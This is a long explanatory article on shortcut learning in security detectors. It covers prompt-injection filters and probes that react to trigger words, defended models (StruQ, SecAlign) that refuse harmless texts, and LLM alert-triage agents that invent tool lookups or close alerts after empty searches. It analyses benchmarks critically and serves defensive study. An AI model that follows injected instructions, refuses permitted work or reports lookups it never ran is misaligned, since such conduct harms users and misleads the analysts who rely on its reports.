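These experiments support a common argument that an explanation can reveal a shortcut but cannot rule one out. An explanation covers only the inputs that somebody examines, and those may not contain the spurious feature. The examiner also has to recognise the feature as spurious. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) gives the example of networks that detected a lung infection in X-rays. The explanation maps highlighted the left and right markers in the same way as the lungs, so an examiner needed outside knowledge to tell which was a fault. A detector can also have more shortcuts than the explanation lists, as with the VPN network, whose scores survived changes to all three bytes in its surrogate tree.

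The argument is too generous to explanations in one respect, because the methods also highlighted tags and watermarks that the models did not use. It is also slightly too strict, because an explanation that does not highlight a specific shortcut is some evidence against it, provided somebody knows the method's error rates. Suppose one detector in five depends on the recording time, and a method highlights the time for 90% of those detectors and 60% of the others. If the method highlights the time, the probability that the detector depends on it rises only from 20% to 27%. If it does not, the probability falls to 6%. Such an explanation is still little evidence against shortcuts that nobody has considered.

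Defenders of explanation methods can reply that a lead is still useful when a detector has thousands of features, and that an intervention test can then confirm it. In the same example, suppose that changing the recording time alters the verdicts of 90% of the detectors that depend on it and 5% of the others. If a detector's verdicts change, the probability that it depends on the recording time rises from 20% to 82% without any explanation, and to 87% if the method had already highlighted the time. The explanation adds little to the evidence from the test, but it may be why somebody tested the recording time.

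Researchers are trying to make these leads more reliable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance to a model across a dataset, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of different models. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), Bacha and George trace a prediction back to regions of particular training images, and report finding small planted patches that conventional methods missed. Leads can also come from the data, as when Müller and colleagues found the silence shortcut by noticing a pattern in the recordings and training a model on one number from each recording.

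Intervention tests can mislead too. A changed verdict shows that the detector depends on the altered property only if the correct answer stays the same, the legitimate evidence is left intact and the result still resembles a real input. For example, trimming a recording removes some legitimate evidence, and no microphone produces four seconds of perfect digital silence. An unchanged verdict does not rule out a shortcut, because other features may carry the same information. If they do, the tester has to change them together.

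## Filters for malicious prompts that react to trigger words

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. If the sender of an email hides an instruction in it to forward the recipient's other messages, an assistant asked to summarise the email may also follow that instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In a jailbreak, users themselves try to get a model to break its safety rules, and in an extraction attack they try to make it reveal confidential text, such as a password in the developer's instructions.

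Many developers use a filter, a classifier that labels each text as malicious or harmless before the model processes it. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) found that most small filters took about 15 milliseconds per text, while GPT-4o took almost eight seconds for the same task. The filter's intended behaviour is to catch text that tries to give the model unauthorised instructions. Individual words are a poor guide to whether a text does this, since a software manual may also explain how to override a setting or ignore a warning.

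### Which collection a text came from

Researchers usually get their attacks from one set of public collections and their harmless texts from another. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) pooled 18 such datasets containing about 105,000 texts in total, 47% of them malicious. For most tests, Fomin merged two very similar datasets, leaving 17. Six of these contain only attacks, five contain only harmless texts, such as company emails, and six contain both. About 61% of the texts are in a dataset with a single label, so a classifier can label them correctly by recognising the dataset. A simple classifier identified the right dataset for 89.1% of the texts.

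Fomin, of the security company Zenity, built detectors called probes. A probe runs a text through an open language model, records the model's internal activity at the end of the user's message, and computes a weighted sum of the recorded numbers. Fomin tested the probes with ordinary cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing. Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled texts at random, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing holds out each dataset in turn, trains the probe on the others, and tests it on the one held out. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

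| Language model | Ordinary cross-validation | One dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The Llama probe's accuracy on one mixed dataset fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when that dataset was left out of training, but on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Results also varied by language model. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of a collection of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, while the smaller Qwen probe detected none.

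A drop in this test shows that the detector does not transfer well, but not that it learned a shortcut. The dataset left out of training may contain a kind of attack that the others lack. Part of the drop may also come from ranking the scores of 17 separately trained probes on one scale, even though the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the mixed datasets. On five mixed datasets, where recognising the dataset does not reveal the label, the gap was still 12.5 percentage points. Fomin takes this to confirm that single-label datasets are not the whole cause. Each mixed dataset may have its own accidental patterns, or its own criteria for what counts as malicious.

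### What deployed filters missed

Fomin also tested four filters that developers already use, running them on the same texts. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 come from Meta, and the other two come from the companies ProtectAI and Deepset. The table gives the share of texts each filter flagged. The last column shows results for the Llama probe, which Fomin always tested on a dataset left out of its training, using a strict threshold.

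| Type of text | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | ProtectAI | Deepset | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 73.6% | 96.6% | 59.5% |
| Injection hidden in outside text | 37.3% | 27.4% | 8.0% | over 99.9% | 53.1% |
| Extraction | 100% | 15.2% | 100% | 100% | 68.7% |
| Harmless texts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 82.4% | 3.7% |

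Some of the low figures reflect what the filters were designed to detect. ProtectAI's filter is meant to detect injections, not plainly worded harmful requests, and Llama Guard is meant to detect harmful conversations. But ProtectAI's filter also missed 92% of the injections hidden in outside text. Deepset's filter caught nearly all the malicious prompts because it flagged almost every text, including most of the harmless ones.

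The perfect scores on extraction may also be misleading. Nearly all of these texts begin with the same instructions from the developer, which contain a secret password and forbid the model to reveal it. None of the harmless texts are described as having this opening. A filter that reacts to the opening would therefore score 100% whatever the user asked next.

In Fomin's paper, a probe did better on hidden injections than Llama Guard and a Llama model prompted to act as a judge, but worse than Prompt Guard 2, when compared at the same false-positive rate. At Prompt Guard 2's rate of 0.4%, the probe found 20.5% of the hidden injections, while Prompt Guard 2 found 37.3%. In the introduction, Fomin wrongly states that probes do better than all three.

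The prompted Llama model caught between 11% and 93% of the hidden injections, depending on which of four versions of its instructions it was given. When told to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% but also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one of the datasets.

### Splitting a model's activity into features

To find out what the probes responded to, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. It works as follows:

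1. At one layer of the language model, the activity for each token is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. A single number usually plays a part in representing many unrelated things.
2. An encoder turns this list into a much longer list of features and sets nearly all of them to zero. For the Llama model there are 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time.
3. A decoder reconstructs the original numbers from the active features. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few active features.
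4. A researcher looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common, such as role play.

Fomin then trained a probe on the features instead of the raw activity, which gives each feature $j$ a weight $w_j$. Retraining the probe without dataset $i$ gives a new weight, $w_j^{(-i)}$. The feature's retention is the smallest share of its original weight that remains when any one dataset is missing:

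$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

For example, if a feature has a weight of 4.0 in the full probe, 1.2 when the password dataset is missing, and at least 3.6 when any other dataset is missing, its retention is 1.2 / 4.0, or 0.3. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B.

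The share depends heavily on the threshold. For the Llama model, it is 14% with a threshold of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Retention measures how much a feature depends on one dataset, and a dependent feature is not necessarily spurious. If only one dataset contains attempts to extract a password, a feature that recognises such attempts will lose weight when that dataset is missing, even though the feature is a sound sign of an attack. Weights can also move between features that tend to be active together, with little change in what the probe responds to.

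When Fomin removed all 14 features, the average area under the curve on the mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between the two kinds of test. Other features may carry the same information, as other bytes did in the VPN detector. The 28% and 44% therefore have the usual limits of explanations. They can guide further tests, but they don't measure the share of verdicts that rest on shortcuts.

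Removing information about the datasets more broadly did not help either. When Fomin removed the 16 patterns in the raw activity that best identified the dataset, average accuracy on the missing datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one collection of email attacks but fell by 34.4 points on the attacks hidden in tool output. Removing random patterns instead made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset seems to also identify its attacks.

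### Harmless sentences with suspicious words

Trigger words are an easier shortcut to test for, because a tester can put them in harmless text. To find such words, Li and Liu compared how common each word was in known attacks and in ordinary prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words not particularly linked to attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three trigger words, in equal numbers, and the researchers checked them by hand. The benchmark, NotInject, contains no attacks, so any alert it triggers is a false alarm.

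Three of the five filters in the 2024 test flagged at least 94% of the sentences. But they also flagged 65% to 73% of ordinary harmless texts, so trigger words explain only part of their false alarms.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) added an intervention test in which they deleted the trigger words from the 113 sentences that had three of them. The table gives the share of harmless texts that each filter flagged.

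| Filter | Ordinary texts | Three trigger words | Same texts, words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Deleting the trigger words cut false alarms from ProtectAI's filter by more than half, so the words clearly mattered there. They also accounted for most of Prompt Guard 2's few false alarms. Deepset's false alarms hardly changed, so its problem is a general tendency to flag text. Deleting three words from a sentence can change its meaning or make it ungrammatical, although Li and colleagues describe the test as changing only the trigger words and not the meaning.

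Their abstract also claims that inserting a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure appears to be the gap between Lakera Guard's first two columns, 9.1% and 58.5%, but the columns cover different texts, and each text in the second set has three trigger words. The two columns may also describe different versions of this commercial service. The 9.1% matches the 2024 result, but 58.5% of the second set's 113 sentences is already 66 false alarms, while Li and Liu found only about 42 in the full set of 339.

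To fix the problem, Li and Liu ran their own filter on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any alert meant the filter was biased. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the filter from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of missed attacks fell slightly, from 24.1% to 22.6%. Part of the improvement may come from a new shortcut, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote NotInject, using a similar procedure, and the filter could have learned to recognise its style. Style is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because false alarms on ordinary harmless texts from other sources also fell, from 18.6% to 14.3%.

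Newer filters do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed*, a September 2026 paper that presents the filter LLaDA-Guard, reports no false alarms for it or for ShieldGemma. For Granite, the worst of the filters compared, the paper reports false alarm rates of 1.8% with one trigger word and 10.6% with three. NotInject has been public since 2024, so developers may have trained on it or on similar texts. A filter that never raises an alert would also get a perfect score.

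Probes can have the same weakness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests mainly learned instruction-like phrasing and trigger words. One probe was at least 99.3% accurate on four collections of malicious requests, but 18.0% to 37.0% accurate on cleaned versions meant to control for these patterns.

### Models trained to resist injection

Developers can train the language model itself to resist injection instead of adding a filter. One such defence, StruQ, separates instructions from outside data with special markers and trains the model to respect the separation. Another, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer a safe answer to one that obeys an injected instruction. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested both on 61 harmless technical texts with trigger words. About half of the texts also dealt with security. The table gives the share each model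 refused.

| Defence and model | General texts | Security texts |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 70.0% | 71.0% |
| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 6.7% | 64.5% |

Li and Zhao conclude that StruQ reacts to trigger words everywhere, while SecAlign reacts to them only in combination with security terms. However, every text in the table contains trigger words. Li and Zhao would have to test the same texts without those words to tell whether SecAlign reacts to the combination or to the subject of security alone.

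The way Li and Zhao chose the texts is a bigger problem. They first ran 1,000 prompts through six models, then selected harmless texts that the undefended models had answered and the defended ones had refused. If a defence refused 5% of harmless texts at random, a tester who kept only the refused texts and ran them again with the same random choices would find a refusal rate of 100%. The selection also affects the claim that defended models catch fewer attacks than undefended ones, because they chose 160 of the 289 attacks for showing that pattern. Li and Zhao acknowledge that the set is meant to show what kinds of failure occur, not how often, but in their abstract they present the lower security as a general finding.

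They also argue that five independent kinds of evidence rule out explanations other than shortcut learning. Each has a plausible alternative or a gap.

| Evidence that Li and Zhao cite | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Defended models failed on 47% to 77% of ordinary tasks at the first step, before seeing any outside text. | Training may have damaged the models in general. The researchers added trigger phrases only to the outside text. |
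| StruQ and SecAlign refuse different harmless texts, but both miss more attacks. | General damage could have the same effect, and the selection of texts favours this result. |
| Defended models miss most attacks that are encoded or indirectly worded, and so lack trigger words. | On Llama, they also miss 68% (StruQ) and 75% (SecAlign) of attacks that try to override instructions, where trigger words should be more common. |
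| Tasks either finish early or run until the limit of ten steps. | A model that keeps producing unusable output will reach the limit whatever the cause. |
| Trigger words go with attacks in the training data, so training should favour them. | This predicts what a model could learn, but does not show what it did learn. |

General damage to the model is an especially serious alternative explanation for StruQ's results. On the ordinary tasks, 69% to 71% of its first responses were unusable, close to the 70% to 71% of harmless texts it refused. If the scoring counted unusable responses as refusals, trigger words might have little to do with the refusal rate. Li and Zhao checked that the unusable responses were not just a formatting mismatch, but their check does not rule out damage to the model.

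Li and colleagues had found much lower figures on a different task. They had models label each NotInject sentence with three trigger words as an injection or not. The models with StruQ or SecAlign wrongly flagged between 0% and 16% of these sentences. Labelling a text is different from responding to it, so the results do not contradict each other, but the lower figures make a general reaction to trigger words less likely.

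There is better evidence for another shortcut, a text's position in the prompt. Li and colleagues gave models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Mistral with SecAlign failed to give a usable answer to the first question in 1.1% of cases and to the second in 89.6%, while the undefended model failed in under 3% of cases on either question. The Llama results are harder to interpret because the second question was in the part of the prompt reserved for outside data, where a defended model is supposed to ignore instructions. Leaving that question unanswered may have been the intended behaviour.

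To test for trigger words in the same way, researchers would need to choose the harmless texts before running any model. They would then need four versions of each text, with and without trigger words and with and without a security theme. They would also need to count refusals separately from unusable output.

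## Language-model agents that judge alerts without checking them

Vendors now sell language-model agents that triage alerts for security operations centres (SOCs). These agents can write a convincing verdict about evidence they never examined, whereas a traffic classifier at least computes its answer from the traffic.

### What a triage agent is supposed to do

Most SOCs collect their logs in a security information and event management system (SIEM), a searchable store that raises an alert when a record matches a detection rule. An agent that triages these alerts should work roughly as an analyst does:

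1. Read the alert and work out what would make it harmless or malicious.
2. Search the logs for related activity by the same machine or user.
3. Look up the files, internet addresses and accounts involved. For a file, this usually means sending its hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, to a service such as VirusTotal.
4. Weigh the results, and search again if something important is missing.
5. Close the alert or escalate it to a more experienced analyst, with a written explanation.

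Wrongly closing an alert can be much worse than wrongly escalating it, which wastes an analyst's time, because nobody may look at a closed alert again (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*).

### A file lookup that never ran

To look something up, a language model writes a request containing a tool's name and parameters. Separate software runs the request and adds the response to the text the model is working from. This arrangement does not prevent the model from skipping the request and describing a result it never received.

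Suppose a SIEM raises an alert because a Bluetooth program on a Windows server has loaded an unfamiliar library, log.dll. The agent closes the alert and writes that VirusTotal found nothing malicious in log.dll. Several different investigations could have led the agent to write this.

| Tool call on record | Response | Does it support the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of log.dll | No detections | Partly, since new malware may not have any detections yet |
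| Lookup of the Bluetooth program | No detections | No, the agent checked the wrong file |
| Lookup of log.dll | Error message | No, the lookup failed |
| None | None | No, the agent made up the result |

An analyst who reads only the written verdict cannot tell these cases apart. If log.dll happens to be harmless, all four agents also pass a test that compares their verdicts with the correct answer.

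### Elastic's evaluation of tool calls

The example is adapted from an evaluation that Elastic built in 2026 to catch this fault. Elastic sells a SIEM with an AI agent, and customers can choose which language model runs the agent. Elastic plants traces of a synthetic intrusion in a live system, in which a program called BluetoothService.exe loads a malicious log.dll. Each model gets the same agent, instructions, tools and data, and works through 21 tasks, three for each of seven skills. The software records every tool call and its parameters, and Elastic anonymises the results before judging them.

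For the malicious file, Elastic uses the hash of the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus products flag by convention. VirusTotal therefore gives the same response on every run, and a verdict of "clean" is always wrong. But the EICAR hash is so widely published that a model may recognise it from pretraining and correctly answer "malicious" without a lookup. Detecting this skipped lookup also requires the tool record.

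The table shows part of Elastic's results from August 2026. Scores go up to 10, and Elastic advises against using a model for tasks where that model scores 5 or below.

| Model | Alert analysis | Multi-step tasks | Listed average for all seven skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 8 | 8.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 8 | 7.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 6 | 7.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 8 | 6 | 7.86 |
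| Gemma 4 31B | 6 | 7 | 7.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 6 | 6.29 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 7 | 4.00 |

No model scored above 8 on the multi-step tasks, which test whether a model carries its findings forward without skipping or inventing steps. Elastic does not publish how often each model made up a lookup, because each score combines several things, such as tool choice and the final verdict.

Each skill has only three tasks, so small differences between models mean little. The table also seems to contain errors, since GPT-5.4's seven scores average 7.57, not 7.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 have identical scores in every column. All the tasks concern one real intrusion, so the results are little evidence of how a model handles the false alarms that fill most of a SOC's queue. Elastic has an interest in showing that its agent works, and the evaluation does not compare that agent with human analysts or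 competing products.

### What an agent scores by closing everything

An agent that closes every alert has high accuracy and no recall, like a detector that never alerts. Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven’t reached* describes a forum post by a practitioner who tested a language model on 348 known false alarms and one synthetic attack. The model was 71% accurate and missed the attack, though one attack is too few to measure recall. Closing all 349 alerts unread would also have missed the attack, but would have been 99.7% accurate.

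Tsegai and colleagues, from two American universities and Google, built a larger test called ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of recorded logs from a staged intrusion through a working SIEM and drew a sample of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by the attack. The agent receives one alert at a time and has to find any further evidence itself. They tested five common ways of organising an agent, all with GPT-4.1:

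- Direct-Prompt makes up to three tool calls and answers.
- ReAct makes up to five, using each result to choose the next call.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine reviews its own decision and may revise it.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) writes checking questions about its decision, answers them and then decides again.

The counts and accuracies in this table are calculated from the rates in the paper.

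| Method | Attack alerts escalated (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 134 | 1 | 92.6% | 0.744 |
| Self-Consistency | 103 | 3 | 90.0% | 0.622 |
| ReAct | 109 | 15 | 89.5% | 0.625 |
| Self-Refine | 110 | 65 | 85.6% | 0.550 |
| Closing every alert | 0 | 0 | 82.0% | 0 |
| CoVe | 67 | 69 | 81.8% | 0.371 |

The best method missed 40% of the attack alerts. CoVe, which used the most computation, got two fewer alerts right than an agent that closes every alert without opening a log. GPT-4.1 is an old model and also did poorly at alert analysis in Elastic's evaluation, so newer models may well do better.

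### Empty searches taken as an all-clear

The agents in ALERT-BENCH did run searches, but ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across all five methods, 211 of the 602 wrong closures followed an investigation that retrieved no records.

An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. The agent may have searched the wrong time window or machine, or the logs may never have reached the SIEM. In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, a Russian article on AI investigators, Antipov (2026) similarly notes that an agent without network logs cannot determine whether a suspicious program contacted an outside server.

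The pattern is probably not due only to some attacks leaving fewer traces, which would make them harder both to find and to recognise. On the 120 attack alerts for which both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often ended up with no records.

The agents also put no more work into closing an alert than into escalating it, although nobody checks closed alerts. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. Agents that reviewed their own decisions introduced more mistakes than they corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 mistakes and introducing 79. In 74 of those 95 cases, it had retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted the ones it had. CoVe corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 132.

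Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA around these findings. One agent investigates and commits to a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA closes an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has investigated thoroughly enough to justify closing it. On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA escalated 218 of the 225 attack alerts and about 12 harmless ones, which gives an F1 score of 0.958.

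A much simpler method does better. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the sample and none of the harmless ones, so escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would give an F1 of 0.989 without any searches. The agents were not trained on the labels, so they could not have learned this shortcut from them, and there is no evidence that AIDA uses it. But any change that makes an agent more suspicious of web errors would also raise its score on this sample, even if the agent doesn't investigate any better.

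The labels are also debatable. An alert is labelled an attack if the staged intruder caused it, and most of these alerts came from scans of a web server. An analyst could reasonably close an alert about one failed web request.

### What other SOC benchmarks grade

Most SOC benchmarks were built for other tasks. In ExCyTIn-Bench (2025), an agent queries tables of security logs to answer questions about an attack. Tsegai and colleagues say the target is the answer rather than a decision to close or escalate an alert. In *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, the security vendor SentinelOne calls this kind of setup a massive improvement over multiple-choice tests, but objects that the data comes from one fictional company on Microsoft's cloud, with eight well-studied attacks and unusually clean tables.

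Meta's *CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests models on sandbox logs from real malware and on 45 threat intelligence reports. SentinelOne describes it as defenders' tasks turned into exams. It tests whether a model can interpret evidence someone else selected, so it cannot show whether an agent would have found that evidence itself.

Two newer benchmarks require more searching. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) has agents hunt for threats in a database of raw Windows event logs. *Secops-es-benchmark* contains five real but non-destructive intrusions mixed with genuine activity from a working network, which penalises agents that raise too many alarms. It has 54 questions with fixed answers and five open investigations, which a language model grades against the evidence. These investigations come closer to grading the process. ALERT-BENCH saves complete transcripts but scores only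 the final decision.

An agent can also answer correctly from memory. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that some models could answer a substantial share of the questions in BOTS v1, a public SOC exercise, with all tools switched off. This control is easy to run on any benchmark of investigation, and it shows how much an agent can score without investigating.

### Copying analysts' past decisions

A company testing an agent on its own alerts rarely knows which were real attacks. But it has its analysts' past decisions, so it can easily measure how often the agent agrees with them.

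Suppose 1,000 past alerts include 20 attacks, and the analysts escalated 12 of them, mistakenly closed the other 8, and handled every harmless alert correctly. An agent that repeats all their decisions has 100% agreement with the analysts but a recall of only 60%. If another agent judges every alert correctly, its recall is 100% but its agreement is 99.2%, because the eight attacks the analysts missed are counted as errors. A company that chose between them by agreement would pick the first agent, which misses those eight attacks.

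Elastic's security team reports that its triage accuracy rose from 60% to 92% with three agents that consult each rule's investigation guide and the reasons analysts gave for closing cases in the previous 30 days. Past closures contain useful local knowledge, such as that a certain backup job always triggers a certain rule. But if the accuracy figure measures agreement with analysts, part of the increase could come from the agents repeating analysts' mistakes.

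People can mistake a correct alert for a false alarm when they trust the software's supplier, as happened in the breach of 3CX, a maker of business phone software. Attackers hid malicious code in the company's desktop app, which customers received as a normal update. Darktrace, another security vendor, reports that security products from CrowdStrike and SentinelOne flagged the app in March 2023. Some customers thought the alerts were false because they trusted 3CX.

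An agent could have made the same mistake without inventing anything, by confirming that 3CX had signed the app, that the file came from 3CX and that many employees used it. These facts were also true of the malicious version, so they didn't help distinguish an attack from a false alarm. The app's behaviour after the update would have been better evidence. If analysts had already closed the first few alerts as false alarms, an agent that consults past closures would also have found a precedent for closing the rest. *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) cites the breach as a reason to demand stronger evidence from agents before they close alerts.

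### Analysts who were told an email was harmless

SOCs often have a person make the final decision as a safeguard. Antipov's October 2026 article opens with the claim, made without naming a study, that analysts whom an AI had told "safe" missed three times as many attacks as those without its advice. The source is probably a Microsoft experiment reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), whose design matches the claim and whose figures give a ratio of 2.7.

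Bono, who works at Microsoft, tested the company's agent for judging emails that employees report as phishing. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. The control group classified 25 emails, shown in random order, without help. The second group saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails the agent called malicious shown first. The third group saw the emails in the same order as the second group but did not know about the agent.

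The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono created some by reversing verdicts and attaching explanations that supported the wrong answer. Each queue had one malicious email with a "harmless" verdict and one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict. The table gives the share of emails that analysts judged wrongly. The control group saw no verdicts.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
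|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |

The share of missed attacks therefore rose from 17% to 46% with the wrong "harmless" verdicts. Each analyst saw one such email, so this is about 26 misses among 56 people, compared with 9 among 52. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the verdicts may not explain all of it, because these emails also came late in the queue, surrounded by harmless ones. The third group saw the emails in the same order without verdicts, but Bono does not report how it did on these attacks.

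It was reasonable for the analysts to trust the agent, because Bono had told them that 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct, and this was true of their queues. Their trust also helped them with harmless emails, on which they raised far fewer false alarms than the control group. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research on automation, calls such misses errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because their tool did not flag it. One remedy from that research, which Bono did not test, is to have people decide before they see the machine's recommendation.

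Bono instead recommends closing emails the agent judges harmless without human review, as Microsoft's product already does, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts anyway. By his own figures, this would let more attacks through. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, as Bono assumes in his less favourable scenario, analysts who see only the emails it flags catch 88% of that 80%, or about 70% of all attacks. If they also review the rest, they catch 54% of the attacks the agent missed, which brings the total to about 81%. In a queue like the one in the experiment, they would read 20 more emails and find, on average, half an additional attack.

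The main argument for skipping the review is that it saves time. Bono reports that analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent, assuming that it made no mistakes and 12% of emails were malicious. With the 80% rate and 20% of emails malicious, they found 3.1 times as many. Most of the gain came from not showing analysts the emails that the agent had judged harmless.

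### Reported gains and shallow deployment

People disagree about how much SOCs rely on such agents. In a March 2026 report, Anton Chuvakin and Oliver Rochford found that most deployments were shallow. They drew on more than 30 vendor briefings, public comments on Reddit and Discord, and interviews with security chiefs and engineers who use the products. According to Help Net Security's account, companies typically let AI add background to alerts, summarise investigations and draft reports, while people keep the decisions. A trial leads to a small deployment that never expands. Chuvakin and Rochford cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that 1% to 5% of the market had adopted AI agents for SOCs in 2025.

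Chuvakin and Rochford also object to vendors who blame slow adoption on customers' fear of change, and argue that many products are not ready. Chuvakin asks for claims specific enough to check, such as the time to a verdict for one type of alert in one environment. Both men have interests of their own. Chuvakin advises customers at Google Cloud, which sells security software, and Rochford co-founded Aunoo AI. Their sources may also overrepresent dissatisfied users, because people often go to forums to complain. Some of their cases are positive, though. One large European company automated phishing triage within weeks, and a conservation charity's only security specialist got deeper investigations for about half the price of the previous human service.

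Sources that report larger gains usually have a commercial interest in them. Rapid7, a security vendor, paid for a survey of 500 security professionals in which 97% reported positive outcomes from AI. Elastic Security Labs says Elastic's own SOC cut triage from 30 minutes to under three. Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn’t* describes an experiment in which 148 professionals investigated faster and more accurately with AI than without it. Dropzone AI made the AI product used in the experiment, which Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) presents as the alliance's own benchmarking study.

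*The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports less favourable results from a 2026 survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the training organisation SANS. In that survey, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, including false alarms, missed new threats and confident answers that turned out to be wrong. This is consistent with Rapid7's 97%, because a tool can save time and still make serious mistakes. Neither survey measured how many attacks the tools missed.

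Independent evidence from a working SOC is rare. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's SOC, where two of them worked as analysts and helped to build an agent. In the last four months, they invited experienced colleagues to use it. Analysts reused the agent's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time. The researchers had no product to sell, but they were studying their own agent, and they estimated the savings by comparing measured times with the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes. The high rate of reuse also does not show that the output was correct, since analysts in Bono's experiment often accepted wrong verdicts.

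Banstola and colleagues found that analysts used the agent more when they could easily check its work. The researchers therefore added a browser that opens the relevant page during each lookup and saves a screenshot for the analyst. If the agent never runs a lookup, the browser saves no screenshot.

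## Detectors in service that caught little

Researchers found most of the faults described so far in tests where they knew which cases were attacks. A school or company that runs a detector every day rarely knows which cases are attacks, so its detector can miss many threats for years without anyone noticing.

### Evolv's claims and the FTC's complaint

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, makes Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner for the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. The company advertised that Express used artificial intelligence to tell weapons from everyday objects, so people could walk through without stopping or emptying their pockets. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against false advertising, approved a complaint against Evolv together with a settlement.

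According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that its Express scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items, raise fewer false alarms than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners. Ferguson (2024), one of the FTC's five commissioners, explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that Express uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of hidden objects.

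The FTC alleged that Express scanners missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a seven-inch knife through one of the scanners and, according to police, later stabbed a classmate with it. Gizmodo, citing the FTC's court filing, reported that scanners had also missed an off-duty police officer's gun but flagged a student's lunchbox.

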